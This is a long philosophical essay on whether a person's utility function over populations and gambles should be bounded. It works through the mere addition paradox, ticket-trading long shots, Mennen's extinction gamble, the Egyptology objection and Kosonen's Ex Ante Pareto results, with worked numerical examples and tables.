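Suppose a person's judgements about populations conflict, and she still holds them all after months of thought. No utility function represents what she wants, but that doesn't make every way of resolving the conflict equally good. The argument from inconsistency therefore doesn't establish that she may adopt a bounded function. Compare someone who believes that her dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, that it is on the 5th, and that the 5th is a Wednesday. Whichever belief she drops, the other two are consistent only with an appointment on Tuesday or Wednesday, so she has no reason to turn up on Sunday. Similarly, which utility functions remain open to a person depends on which of her preferences conflict.

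### Ranking outcomes and ranking gambles

The judgements in the mere addition paradox are about sure outcomes, whereas boundedness is a matter of how a person ranks gambles. Let N now stand for a population's total welfare and k for any positive constant, and compare

U = N and U = N / (N + k).

Both functions rise whenever total welfare rises, so they rank all totals of zero or more in the same order. If k is one million, the bounded function gives A a utility of 0.091, A+ 0.123, B 0.138 and Z 0.999. A person who resolves the paradox by accepting that Z is better than A can therefore use either function. If she resolves it differently, and some scale v with no negative values describes her new ranking, then v / (v + k) describes it equally well and never exceeds 1.

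Her views about populations can still matter indirectly. If she decides there is an ideal population size, and there is also a limit to how well a life can go, then some outcome is best and her utility has an upper limit. If she gives up separability, she loses a major argument for unbounded utility, but that isn't itself an argument for bounded utility.

The two functions disagree about gambles, and how much they disagree depends on k. Suppose she can have a total of N for certain, or a chance p of some larger total and otherwise nothing. Under the bounded function, the gamble can be better only if p is above N / (N + k), however large the prize. For population A, that threshold is 1 in 11 if k is one million, and about 1 in ten billion if k is a million billion. Even after choosing a bounded function of this form, she still has to choose k, and her ranking of sure outcomes doesn't help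 with that either.

Some conflicts about risk also don't help decide whether utility is bounded, because they involve only modest prizes. In the version of Allais's example with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, many people make two choices that conflict. If the utility of nothing is 0, one choice implies that the utility of $2,400 is more than 33/34, or 0.971, of the utility of $2,500, and the other implies that it is less. Whichever choice people give up, both bounded and unbounded functions fit the one they keep. If they decide the ratio is more than 33/34, the utility of m dollars could be the square root of m, which is unbounded and gives a ratio of 0.980, or m / (m + 1,000), which is bounded and gives 0.988. If they decide it is less, the utility could be m, which is unbounded, or m / (m + 10,000), which is bounded.

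### Three commitments about risk

The argument depends on a conflict among judgements about small chances of enormous gains. Beckstead and Thomas begin with a case in which God gives a dying person a ticket that she can hand to the reaper for more time alive. Suppose the ticket is good for one happy year and she can trade it as often as she likes. Each trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999. After 20,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^20,000 years but has only about a one-in-490-million chance of working.

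She might have three commitments:

- **Trading:** she prefers each new ticket to the one before it, however many years she already has.
- **Refusal:** she prefers one year for certain to any ticket with less than a one-in-100-million chance of working, however many years it promises.
- **Transitivity:** if each ticket is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

She can keep any two of the three, but not all three. The table shows the results of several ways of ranking the tickets, where N is the number of happy years.

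| Way of ranking tickets | Trading | Refusal | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = N | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| U = N / (N + 10 million) | Breaks after 10 trades | Keeps | Keeps |
| Keeping both judgements about tickets | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
| U = 1 + log10(N), with death tonight at 0 | Breaks after 998 trades | Breaks | Keeps |

If U = N, every trade multiplies expected utility by 9.99, so she accepts them all and ends up with the long shot. If U = N / (N + k), a trade is worthwhile only while N is below 899k. If k is 10 million, she stops when she has a 99% chance of ten billion years. She also refuses the long shots, because one year is worth about one ten-millionth of the upper limit, and a chance below one in 100 million can't be worth that much. A bounded function with a much larger k would violate Refusal too.

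The logarithmic function is unbounded but grows slowly. With it, she turns down the 10^20,000 years but would accept a ticket for 10^(490 million) years at the same odds, so she breaks both Trading and Refusal. An unbounded utility function lets her keep two of the commitments only if it grows quickly enough.

In a comment under Francis's *Paper summary*, an online summary of Beckstead and Thomas's argument, one reader preferred to give up transitivity and compared the choices to non-transitive dice. In one such set, the first die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, each on two faces, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7. The first die beats the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third, and the third the first, equally often. "More likely to turn out better" is therefore an intransitive relation. But it doesn't measure how much better things turn out, and all three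 dice average 5. A person who cares about the size of the prize, as anyone tempted by these trades does, needs a different reason to reject transitivity.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests another response to Beckstead and Thomas, which is that people can sometimes choose to violate formal decision theory without being irrational. If the theory leads to paradox, they can carry on without it, as they have for most of history. This response is attractive when the choice involves 10^20,000 years. But a person who uses expected utility only for ordinary stakes doesn't need to decide whether her utility is bounded, so she isn't adopting a bounded function.

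These commitments conflict in the way that the argument from inconsistency requires, and people could hold them without any views about population size. But consistency alone doesn't favour the bounded function over U = N, so a person needs a further reason to give up Trading instead of Refusal.

### Changing as little as possible

When Mennen argued on LessWrong that human utility is bounded, a reader replied that people don't really have utility functions, bounded or unbounded, and can only make their preferences less inconsistent. They could adopt consistent preferences that are wildly different from normal ones, or become more consistent while staying close to normal. The reader recommended staying close, and thought that this meant choosing a bounded function, because agreeing to pay Pascal's mugger would be insane.

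This gives a reason to prefer one repair to another, which the argument from inconsistency does not. But it is unclear how to measure the distance between old preferences and new ones. If we count commitments, U = N and a suitable bounded function each violate one of the three. If we count individual choices, each function reverses infinitely many. If we give more weight to choices people are likely to face, the two functions do almost equally well, because a bounded function with a large k is nearly linear at ordinary scales.

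It seems better to weigh judgements by how sure a person is of them. Most people are probably surer that they would refuse a one-in-490-million chance than that they would risk anything to turn 10^5,000 years into 10^5,001, so for them, revising as little as possible favours a bound. Someone else may be equally sure that saving a stranger matters just as much however many other people exist. Bounding utility both above and below would require her to give up that conviction as well as Trading, so adopting U = N may require less revision.

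Revising preferences as little as possible can also preserve mistakes. Bartels's participants cared about the proportion of people saved, so adopting a utility function that values proportions would require the least revision. But that function might then include a value they don't endorse on reflection.

### Reflective equilibrium and its starting point

Reflective equilibrium allows larger changes, because a principle can overturn a judgement as well as the reverse. Another reader, who objected to Mennen on these grounds, admitted that his donations would probably be the same if the best charities were ten times as effective, but denied that his "real" ethics ignored how many lives he saved. On reflection he thought the number mattered, so he tried to overrule his intuition.

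Mennen answered that overruling an intuition requires an explicit reason. He had one for small numbers of lives, because any smooth utility function is nearly linear over them. But this reason doesn't apply to astronomically large numbers, and he knew of no other that did. On his view, reflection makes people's preferences more linear at ordinary scales but doesn't change their refusal to pay Pascal's mugger.

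People who reflect equally carefully may adopt different utility functions. Suppose Ann and Beth both start with the three commitments. Ann thinks about Pascal's mugger first, adopts a bounded function, and later decides that refusing some trades is acceptable. Beth thinks about the trades first, adopts U = N, and later decides that accepting long shots is acceptable. Both have made their principles and judgements agree without making a logical mistake.

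Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses this difficulty in general terms. It examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her would value it, for example one with full information and coherent values. If a robot had a utility function written into its design, we could read it off and improve the robot's knowledge without changing its values. People have no such function written down. Their values are a jumble, which the idealisation is supposed to make coherent.

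Many procedures could idealise a person's preferences, with different results. For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods or logical errors but still turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who would react in the same way has to decide whether her idealised self should read it. If the order in which she reads books and has experiences affects which preferences she ends up with, full information won't determine a single answer. Nor does it settle how much weight she should give a simple principle against a firm intuition.

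She might let her present attitudes choose the procedure, but they may also conflict or be mistaken. She might instead use the procedure that her idealised self would choose. But brainwashing can pass this test, because a brainwashed person may well approve of what happened to her. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become, and that at some point they have to create themselves by choosing.

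If this is right, there may be no fact about whether Ann or Beth has discovered the utility function she had all along. But inconsistent preferences still rule out some utility functions. Carlsmith thinks that different idealised versions of a person may agree on much, and that hardly any of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible.

Inconsistency also doesn't always leave a choice open. One of his examples is Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the third, so his dispositions already settle how to resolve the inconsistency. If most people have a similar disposition about the three commitments, the choice between bounded and unbounded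 utility isn't open for them either.

### Explaining an intuition away

A person can also resolve a conflict by finding that one of her intuitions has an unreliable source. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists addressed the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues hold that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion or take a position on whether avoiding it is desirable, and they disagree about the reasons for their shared claim.

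Some of those reasons are about how people think. Very large numbers are hard to grasp. People may imagine themselves as members of each population and prefer the one where they would be better off. They are bad at adding up many small amounts, so they may fail to see how a huge number of slightly good lives could be very valuable. And they may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life.

Dropping the intuition might help someone resolve the mere addition paradox, but she still wouldn't know whether U = N or U = N / (N + k) represents her attitude to gambles. She could apply the same explanations to the three commitments. If people can't grasp 10^20,000 years, Refusal is suspect. But if they are bad at adding up small amounts, so is Trading, since a risk of 0.1% feels negligible but 20,000 such risks make death almost certain. It isn't obvious which side these doubts undermine more.

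The statement also mentions giving more weight to practically relevant cases than to infeasible ones. This could help a theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because populations as large as Z may never be possible. But it leaves the choice between bounded and unbounded utility more open, since the two differ most over gambles people are least likely to face.

Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, argues that the conditions in Arrhenius's impossibility theorems aren't equally compelling. One requires that, for any existing population, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living. Total utilitarians reject this, and they aren't obviously wrong. But hardly anyone denies that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones, although the average view implies that it can be worse. A person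 can therefore use the more compelling conditions to argue against the weakest one.

He adds that a false principle may still be nearly true. Newton's mechanics is false, but that is no reason to doubt that apples fall. Trading could likewise be right about every gain that people have experience of and wrong about far larger ones. Giving it up is therefore a smaller concession than it first appears. But someone who prefers U = N can say the same about Refusal, because ignoring tiny chances is good advice whenever the prizes are of ordinary size.

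### Scope insensitivity as bias or value

Many psychologists regard scope insensitivity as an error, though it might seem to support bounded utility directly if people care less and less about each additional life. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, when the alleged risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

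The essay describes two explanations for what people pay to save birds or lives. They may imagine a single typical victim, such as one bird covered in oil, and respond to that image. Or they may be buying moral satisfaction, and spend enough to feel they have done their duty. Either way, the payments are weak evidence of how much they value each extra rescue.

Slovic writes in *Valuing life* that diminishing sensitivity exposes "profound incoherence" in how people value lives. They protect a life vigorously if it is the only one at risk, but the same life loses its value to them when many others are also at risk. A defender of diminishing value can reply that Slovic assumes what he needs to prove. If a person thinks the thousandth rescue matters less than the first, calling her insensitive only expresses disagreement with her.

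That reply would work if her concern for each additional life decreased as the total number of lives increased. But in these studies, her concern seems to start afresh with each request. Suppose she values saving n people from a disaster at the square root of n. Saving 1,000 people in each of two disasters is worth 31.6 + 31.6 = 63.2, but saving 2,000 in a single disaster is worth only 44.7. The same number of people survive either way, so her valuation depends on how they are grouped. Unless she cares about the number of disasters itself, these are the same outcome, and a utility function can't assign two values to one outcome.

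The survey about birds in oil ponds illustrates the problem. Suppose one person would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, and that these amounts measure utility. A function of the form n / (n + k), where n is the number of birds saved, fits if k is about 202, which means that the first 202 birds supply half of all the value that birds could have. If n is instead the total number of birds, and a million already exist, saving another 2,000 is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The function then implies that she would pay nothing to save 2,000 birds, although people in the survey said they would pay about $80.

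Diminishing concern does not have to reach a limit either. *Scope Insensitivity* cites evidence that people's perception of deaths follows Weber's law, meaning that they respond to proportional changes. The natural utility function for such a person is logarithmic and therefore unbounded, so she would still accept a gamble with a very small chance of winning if the prize were large enough.

Scope insensitivity is therefore poor evidence for bounded utility, even if it reflects what people value. The scope insensitivity in these studies is probably mostly an error. That doesn't show that people's real values are linear at every scale, because correcting a mistake about thousands of birds gives little evidence about how people value 10^20,000 years.

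### Whether it matters if there are moral facts

Some philosophers think that inconsistency is easier to accept if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is false. Moberger quotes Shelly Kagan's remark to Temkin that if morality is just a tool, the best tool might be an inconsistent one. Neither Kagan nor Temkin was prepared to abandon realism for this reason. Jeff McMahan considers the problems of population ethics the greatest challenge to realism, because any complete and coherent theory may have intolerable implications.

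Arrhenius has suggested that people could worry less about the contradictions if moral judgements express attitudes instead of beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, but conflicting attitudes are a problem mainly because a person can't act on all of them, and people hardly ever have to choose between vast populations. Moberger objects that the prospect of worrying less is no reason to think that moral judgements express attitudes. He adds that many philosophical paradoxes have little practical importance. For example, thought experiments about teleportation reveal tensions in our idea of personal identity, but few people conclude that claims about identity merely express attitudes.

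Christopher Cowie goes further and argues that if Arrhenius's conditions are part of what "good" means, and they contradict one another, then nothing can be good, just as nothing can be a round square. Moberger replies that someone who denied part of a word's meaning would sound bewildering, and total utilitarians, who deny at least one of the conditions, don't. Zuber and colleagues also deny that the plausible principles leading to the Repugnant Conclusion are a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

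The dispute over moral realism affects what "open" means. If there are moral facts, a person's conflicting intuitions may be evidence about them, but the conflict doesn't entitle her to pick an answer. She may be uncertain whether the right utility function is bounded, but the question has an answer unless the facts permit more than one attitude to risk. Yudkowsky's principle then matters less, because her existing preferences could be wrong.

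If there are no such moral facts, the choice may be open, and Achmiz's option of keeping the inconsistency becomes harder to criticise. But the person still has to accept or refuse each ticket, so she can't avoid the problem entirely. A defender of the bounded function also can't say that it is correct independently of what anyone wants, and can only recommend it to people who, on reflection, care more about Refusal than Trading.

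### What would settle the matter

Researchers could show people the three commitments, explain the contradiction, and ask which commitment they would give up. Half the participants should consider the trades first, and the other half the long shot. If nearly everyone gave up the same commitment whichever came first, and did so again months later, they would be like Giovanni, whose inconsistency leaves little open. If the order determined the answer, they would be like Ann and Beth.

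The researchers should also ask people when they would stop trading, then ask again with a smaller risk. Suppose each trade reduces the probability by 0.01%, a tenth as much as before. Someone with U = N / (N + 10 million) would make 11 trades instead of 10. Someone with the logarithmic function would make 9,998 instead of 998, and someone with U = N would never stop. Someone who makes few extra trades when the risk is much smaller is behaving as if her utility has a limit, although no finite set of answers can prove that it does.

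Hypothetical answers about such long lives may not mean much, and some people will have no view about the eleventh trade. For them the choice of utility function would be open even if their judgements about populations were consistent, because they lack the preferences that distinguish a bounded function from an unbounded one.

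## Whether a bounded utility function fits people's judgements better

If a person's preferences don't settle whether her utility function is bounded, she can ask which kind of function better fits the judgements she is surest of. Mennen thinks bounded functions clearly do, and his main example involves no tiny probabilities. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. He expects almost everyone to choose the first option and to think the gamble crazy. Yet under the unbounded function U = N, where N is the number of good lives, the gamble has ten times the expected utility.

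The bounded function U = N / (N + k) can give the popular answer. Under it, the sure option is better when

10^100 / (10^100 + k) > 0.1 × 10^102 / (10^102 + k),

which is true exactly when k is below 10^101. A larger k puts the limit further above the value of a single life, and if the limit is too high, the function recommends the gamble after all.

The example is strong evidence against U = N but weaker evidence for a bound. Under the unbounded function U = 1 + log10(N), with extinction at 0, taking the gamble also has a lower expected utility than refusing it (10.3 against 101). But under the same function, a 10% chance of 10^1,010 people would be worth taking. A person's utility function is bounded only if, at some probabilities, she would refuse the gamble however large N was.

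Another of Mennen's examples has the same weakness. In it, you can either live n more years of normal life, or live the coming year and then relive it n times, losing your memory of it each time. If a life were worth the sum of its years, and the coming year were better than average, you should choose to relive it. Hardly anyone would, because people care how their experiences fit together. Someone can care about that and still think there is no limit to how good a life could be.

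### Whether extinction is a special case

One reader objected that Mennen's gamble is unfair to linear utility because extinction is much worse than "a population of zero" sounds, since it destroys everything humanity could have become. If extinction has a utility of −X and U = N otherwise, the sure option is better when X is above 10^101.

Mennen replied that any fixed penalty becomes negligible as the populations grow. If X is 10^102, a person with this function refuses the original gamble but still gives up 10^104 lives for a 10% chance of 10^106.

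The reader then said that no finite number of lives would justify a 90% chance of extinction, which amounts to putting an upper bound on utility. On a scale where extinction has utility 0 and humanity's present prospects have utility 1, if a 10% chance of an outcome with utility u is never better than those prospects, 0.1 × u can't exceed 1, so u can't exceed 10. The reader also refused any utopia that came with more than a 51% chance of extinction, which lowers the limit to about 2.

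The reader also suggested giving absolute priority to avoiding extinction, which would make the bound unnecessary. But someone with that priority would refuse utopia if it raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Someone who draws the line at 51% presumably accepts some smaller risks.

Another reader was inclined to take the gamble and thought people refuse it because they treat the exponents, 100 and 102, as if they were the populations. Mennen agreed that insensitivity to numbers is usually a mistake, but he still couldn't believe he ought to risk a 90% chance of destroying everything to enlarge a civilisation that had already succeeded.

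### How high the bound should be

Units of utility are arbitrary, so the height of a bound is meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes. With U = N / (N + k), the limit is k + 1 times as far above extinction as a single life is. The table shows what different values of k imply for someone choosing on behalf of eight billion people who are the only people in existence.

| k | Value of a second eight billion lives, compared with the first | Smallest chance worth taking in place of eight billion lives | Mennen's gamble |
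|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6% | 89% | Refuses |
| 1 trillion | 98% | 1 in 126 | Refuses |
| 10^20 | Almost 100% | 1 in 12.5 billion | Refuses |
| 10^110 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 10^100 | Accepts |

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay, argues for bounded utility. One objection to it was that no bound is useful, because a low one looks like scope insensitivity and a very high one is indistinguishable in practice from having none. The author replied that the bound is far above anything we could hope for in a good future, but not wildly far above it.

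The objection is right about the first and last rows. With a high bound, other long shots raise the same problem as the mugger. Any bound limits how much a person would pay in a single mugging, but Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that a mugger who keeps coming back might still take everything the person has.

Kosonen opens with a dialogue in which Satan tosses a coin for Pascal every fifty years. Heads creates an enormous number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain to everyone on Earth. The chance of heads ever coming up is one in a googolplex, but Satan makes the prize big enough for Pascal to keep accepting the gamble. Pascal would accept even if his utility function were bounded, provided that the upper bound was very high and the lower bound very low.

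The second row is more attractive. With k at a trillion, a person values a second eight billion lives almost as much as the first, yet refuses to risk the first eight billion on a chance below 1 in 126, however large the gain. But this function fits people's judgements less well at larger scales. Many people who refuse a 90% risk of extinction at 10^100 lives would probably accept a 1% risk for a hundredfold gain. A person whose utility is N / (N + k) would refuse even the 1% risk, however large the gain, unless k were more than 10^98. With k that large, she would risk eight billion lives on a chance as low as about 1 in 10^88 if the gain were large enough.

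A utility function that approaches its limit more slowly can fit all of these answers. For example, someone maximizing the expected value of log10(N) / (log10(N) + 500) would reject Mennen's gamble, accept the 1% risk, and refuse to exchange eight billion lives for any chance below about 1 in 51 of a larger number. However, under this function a second eight billion lives are worth only 3% as much as the first.

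### Distant people and ancient Egypt

All these figures assume that nobody else exists. If m other people exist whatever one does, adding w more raises U = N / (N + k) by

[k / (m + k)] × w / (w + m + k).

The first factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The other factor is the original function with m + k in place of k. Learning about a million distant people therefore has the same effect on a person's decisions as raising k by a million. If she learns that 10^110 people live elsewhere, she should take Mennen's gamble on behalf of the people here.

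The effect also occurs in less extreme choices. Let k be one billion, and compare adding one billion lives for certain with an even chance of adding three billion or none. If nobody else exists, the sure option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If 100 billion other people exist, the gamble has the higher expected utility, at 0.99024 compared with 0.99020. The gamble becomes the better option once the number of other people passes two billion, although neither option affects any of them.

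Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. Jefferson McMahan used it in 1981 against theories like the average view, on which the value of having a child depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* applies it to attitudes to risk. The total view was supposed to let people ignore ancient Egypt, but someone who combines it with a bounded function like this one may need to study Egyptology before choosing between gambles.

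Past lives don't affect which option is best under U = N, because they add the same amount to every option, but they can under N / (N + k), at least when the stakes are large. A reply to the forum question *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* is therefore wrong to call worrying about ancient Egypt irrelevant and futile for both bounded and unbounded functions.

Uncertainty about how many other people exist makes this dependence stranger. In the choice between one billion lives and an even chance of three billion, the sure option is better by 0.125 in expected utility if no one else exists, while the gamble is better by only 0.00005 if 100 billion others do. A person who thinks there is more than about a 1 in 2,700 chance that she is alone with the people she can affect, and otherwise expects 100 billion others, should therefore choose the sure option. She doesn't need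 to study Egyptology before choosing, but only because she acts as if almost certainly no one else exists.

Kosonen describes a related case from Beckstead and Thomas, in which one project helps only if humanity's past was great, as it probably was, and another helps only if it was mediocre. Let k be one billion again, and suppose there is a 99% chance that the past contained a trillion good lives and a 1% chance that it contained a billion. The first project can't be worth more than 0.00099, even if it would create infinitely many lives, because a trillion lives already bring the function so close to its limit. The second is worth 0.0017 if it would create a billion lives. A person with this function should therefore choose a 1% chance of doing a moderate amount of good over a 99% chance of doing any amount of good, however large.

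The function U = 1 − e^(−N/k) avoids the basic version of the objection because unaffected people don't change how it ranks options. But it has no lower bound once total welfare can be negative. A person with this function would ignore tiny chances of paradise but make almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad hell.

Wilkinson also argues against people who agree that a *known* past shouldn't matter. If someone is extremely unsure how much value the past contained, a modest sure benefit hardly changes the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level. A gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can change it more. For some kinds of uncertainty, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level and a better chance of reaching some, so it is better by a principle called stochastic dominance. Even someone who refuses the gamble when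 she knows what happened in Egypt therefore has to accept it when she is unsure enough. The exponential function can't rank the options in Wilkinson's example, because both have infinitely negative expected utility.

Defenders of bounded utility have a good reply to the full argument for fanaticism. As Kosonen reports it, the argument derives fanaticism from three premises: stochastic dominance, the irrelevance of a known past, and a principle about learning that resembles the Countable Sure Thing Principle. But if fanaticism is true, stochastic dominance and the principle about learning contradict each other in St Petersburg gambles, so the three premises can't all be true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) maintains that an argument of this kind survives Russell's and Zachary Goodsell's objections to it.

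This reply doesn't answer the numerical examples, which assume only that a known past is irrelevant. A defender can add that the examples matter less in practice. One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* pointed out that we usually add value a little at a time and would notice if additional value began to matter less. If eight billion people already exist, an even chance of saving 3,000 lives is better than saving 1,000 for certain, whatever happened in Egypt.

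It is also unclear how firmly people believe that distant lives are irrelevant to the value of a new one. Many participants in Caviola and colleagues' surveys seemed to judge populations partly by their average happiness, which makes the value of a new life depend on how happy everyone else is. The Egyptology objection may therefore persuade philosophers who accept the total view more than it persuades the public.

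### Overruling everyone affected

Suppose two people can either each have a welfare of 49 for certain or let a coin toss decide whether both get 100 or both get nothing. Each expects 50 from the coin toss, so if they care only about their expected welfare, both prefer it. Suppose also that the bounded utility function is N/(N + k), where N is total welfare and k is 100. The sure option, with a total of 98, has a utility of 0.49, while the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.33, so the function ranks the sure option higher even though both people prefer the coin toss.

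Kosonen proves that any way of combining the total view with utility bounded above and below violates Ex Ante Pareto. This principle says that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone.

A defender might answer that the two people should be cautious about their own welfare too. If each also uses the function w / (w + 100), where w is her own welfare, both prefer the sure 49 and the conflict disappears.

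But Kosonen shows that it returns when other people's welfare depends on the same coin toss. Suppose Alice uses this function and must choose between 50 for certain and a gamble that gives her 200 on heads and 10 on tails. The gamble has a higher expected utility for her, 0.38 against 0.33. Whatever she chooses, other people will have a total welfare of 10,000 on heads and zero on tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility of the total |
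|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes 50 | 10,050 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Alice takes the gamble | 10,200 | 10 | 0.54 |

On heads, the world is already so good that Alice's gain hardly counts, while on tails her loss counts in full. Under this function, she should therefore not gamble, although the gamble is better for her and affects no one else.

Changing Alice's attitude to risk can't solve the problem in general. Suppose she considers an even chance of gaining or losing one unit of welfare at least as good as no change. If the overall ranking matched hers whatever the total welfare of everyone else, each additional unit of welfare would have to raise utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility would have no upper limit. If she instead considers the bet no better than no change, each unit lost would have to lower utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility would have no lower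 limit. If utility has both limits, then, the overall ranking will differ from hers at some level of everyone else's total welfare.

Defenders of a bounded utility function can perhaps accept its result for the shared coin toss. The function is risk-averse there because both people would lose together, much as someone might want to be sure of one flourishing planet. Its result in Alice's case is harder to defend, because overruling her benefits nobody.

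 Alice's case is harder to defend, because overruling her benefits nobody.

The conflict also means that someone who combines the total view with bounded utility can't rely on Harsanyi's theorem, one of the best-known supports for the total view, because the theorem uses a principle of this kind as a premise. Kosonen doesn't conclude that utility is unbounded. Ignoring small probabilities leads to similar conflicts, so the principle gives no reason to prefer doing that to bounding utility. The average view avoids the conflict if there is a limit to how well one life can go, but it implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

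### Saving lives near the limit

A bounded utility function doesn't have to stop rising. For example, 1 − 1/N^2, which came up in an online discussion of bounded utility, always increases with N. It therefore never reaches the maximum described by a critic in the same discussion, who objected that it can't be acceptable to kill an unimaginable number of people just because 3^^^3 others remain and "my happiness meter is maxed out anyway."

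The problem returns when there is risk. Under 1 − 1/N^2, ten lives for certain have a utility of 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3^^^3 lives has an expected utility of about 0.9. Someone with this function would sacrifice all but ten of those people to remove a 10% risk of extinction. With N / (N + k), they would make the same kind of trade if more than 9k people were sure to survive. Raising k raises that threshold, but it also makes small chances of saving very many people more attractive.

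Additional lives also lose out to trivial goods, because each one adds less utility the more people exist. This matters only when lives are weighed against something whose value hasn't shrunk, because in a choice that involves only lives, their values all shrink together.

Kosonen gives an example from Beckstead and Thomas in which the outcomes of two options depend on a coin toss. On heads, option A creates a huge number of happy lives, and option B creates far more. On tails, A gives one person a headache, and B gives two people headaches. Suppose that k is one billion, that a headache reduces welfare by a millionth of the welfare in a good life, and that total welfare on tails is otherwise zero. If A creates two trillion trillion lives on heads, no number of extra lives in B can make up for the second headache.

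A lower bound similarly implies that adding one lollipop if a coin lands tails can outweigh adding any number of miserable lives if it lands heads, provided the heads outcome is already bad enough. Hardly anyone would accept that on reflection, and it is probably the worst result for bounded utility in this section. Unbounded utility doesn't imply this, but it lets a tiny chance of creating enough lives outweigh any number of actual deaths.

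A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised a different worry, that someone approaching the highest possible utility would care less and less about each new thing and end up in a jaded "utility death". But utility describes which gambles a person prefers, not how she feels. Someone close to her limit would be unwilling to risk what she has for more, but she could still enjoy every day enormously.

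### Adding terms for other things people value

Defenders in the same online discussion answered many of these examples by giving the function several bounded terms. Anything people would make a modest effort to get can have its own term. One suggested term was for relative achievement, the proportion of the possible good that someone achieves.

The function no longer recommends the massacre if half of utility comes from 1 − 1/N^2, where N is the number of survivors, and the other half from the proportion of possible lives that survive. Keeping only ten people out of 3^^^3 then has a utility of about 0.5, while accepting a 10% risk of extinction to keep everyone has an expected utility of 0.9.

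Including relative achievement in utility can also keep distant people from changing which option is better, provided that it counts only the lives at stake in the choice. Suppose the choice is between saving one billion lives for certain and an even chance of saving three billion. Half of utility comes from relative achievement and half from N / (N + 1), where N is the total number of lives in billions, including distant people. The sure option achieves a third of what is possible, and the gamble achieves half on average. The gamble has higher expected utility whether nobody else exists (0.44 against 0.42) or 100 billion others do (0.75 against 0.66). Relative achievement adds little to the case for paying Pascal's mugger, because it contributes at most half a unit of utility for saving all of his victims, however many there are.

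The drawback is that this function can favor saving a larger proportion of people over saving more people. Like Bartels's participants, someone with this function would rather save 225 people out of 300 than 230 out of 900. "Possible good" also depends on which options are available, so the same outcome can have different utilities in different choices. A person who allows this may have circular preferences.

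With enough terms, either a bounded or an unbounded function can match any finite list of consistent judgements. If a bounded function fits because a term was added for each counterexample, the fit is therefore weak evidence that utility is bounded. Bounding the terms does have an advantage, because it prevents any single term from growing until it outweighs the rest.

### Imagining the best possible world

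*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies most on introspection. When its author imagines repeatedly improving a utopia, either by adding happy people or by making one person happier, the changes seem to approach an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe would never feel this, because each new paperclip would add as much value as the last. The author allows that other people's values may be more like the paperclip case.

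However, diminishing returns don't imply a limit, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Kosonen's *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism*. It would be hard to tell by introspection whether the total value of imagined improvements approaches a ceiling or grows without limit by smaller and smaller amounts.

The feeling could also come from running out of ideas. A sympathetic reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* shared the intuition that a life can only get so good, but wondered whether it reflects people's tendency to get used to whatever they have. The reader also thought utility might be unbounded in ways people neglect, especially for suffering. Imagining a dystopia would be a useful check, since someone who finds a best possible world but no worst one has a utility function that is bounded above but not below.

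### Questions that would tell the functions apart

The next table compares four functions on three judgements that many people find attractive. The entries for the bounded functions hold if k is small enough that Mennen's gamble is worth rejecting whatever the prize. The entries in the last column hold if people care only about their expected welfare.

| Function | Refuses a 10% chance however large the prize | Ignores people the choice doesn't affect | Respects unanimous preferences |
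|---|---|---|---|
| U = N | No | Yes | Yes |
| U = 1 + log10(N) | No | No | No |
| U = N / (N + k) | Yes | No | No |
| U = 1 − e^(−N/k) | Yes | Yes | No |

No function of total welfare alone fits all three judgements. Only the plain sum and exponential functions make choices independent of unaffected people. Of these, only the plain sum always agrees with unanimous preferences, but it implies that Mennen's gamble is worth taking. So whether bounded utility fits better depends on which of these judgements people are least willing to give up.

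Researchers could test whether a bounded utility function fits people's judgements better by offering them Mennen's choice with a prize that rises from 10^102 lives to 10^1,010, and then to any number they choose. The same people would choose between one billion lives and a 50% chance of three billion, once with nobody else in existence and once with 100 billion people on distant planets. They would also choose on behalf of two other people who both prefer a shared coin toss.

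If people refuse a prize of 10^102 lives but accept one of 10^1,010, Mennen's example supports slowly growing utility instead of a bound. If they refuse every prize but change their answer when they hear about the distant planets, N / (N + k) fits their judgements well, and the Egyptology objection is wrong about what they think. If they refuse every prize and don't change their answer when they hear about the distant planets, only the exponential function fits, and the researchers should ask what they would sacrifice to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of vast suffering. No function of total welfare can represent the judgements of anyone who would not give up much to avoid that chance, however vast the suffering.

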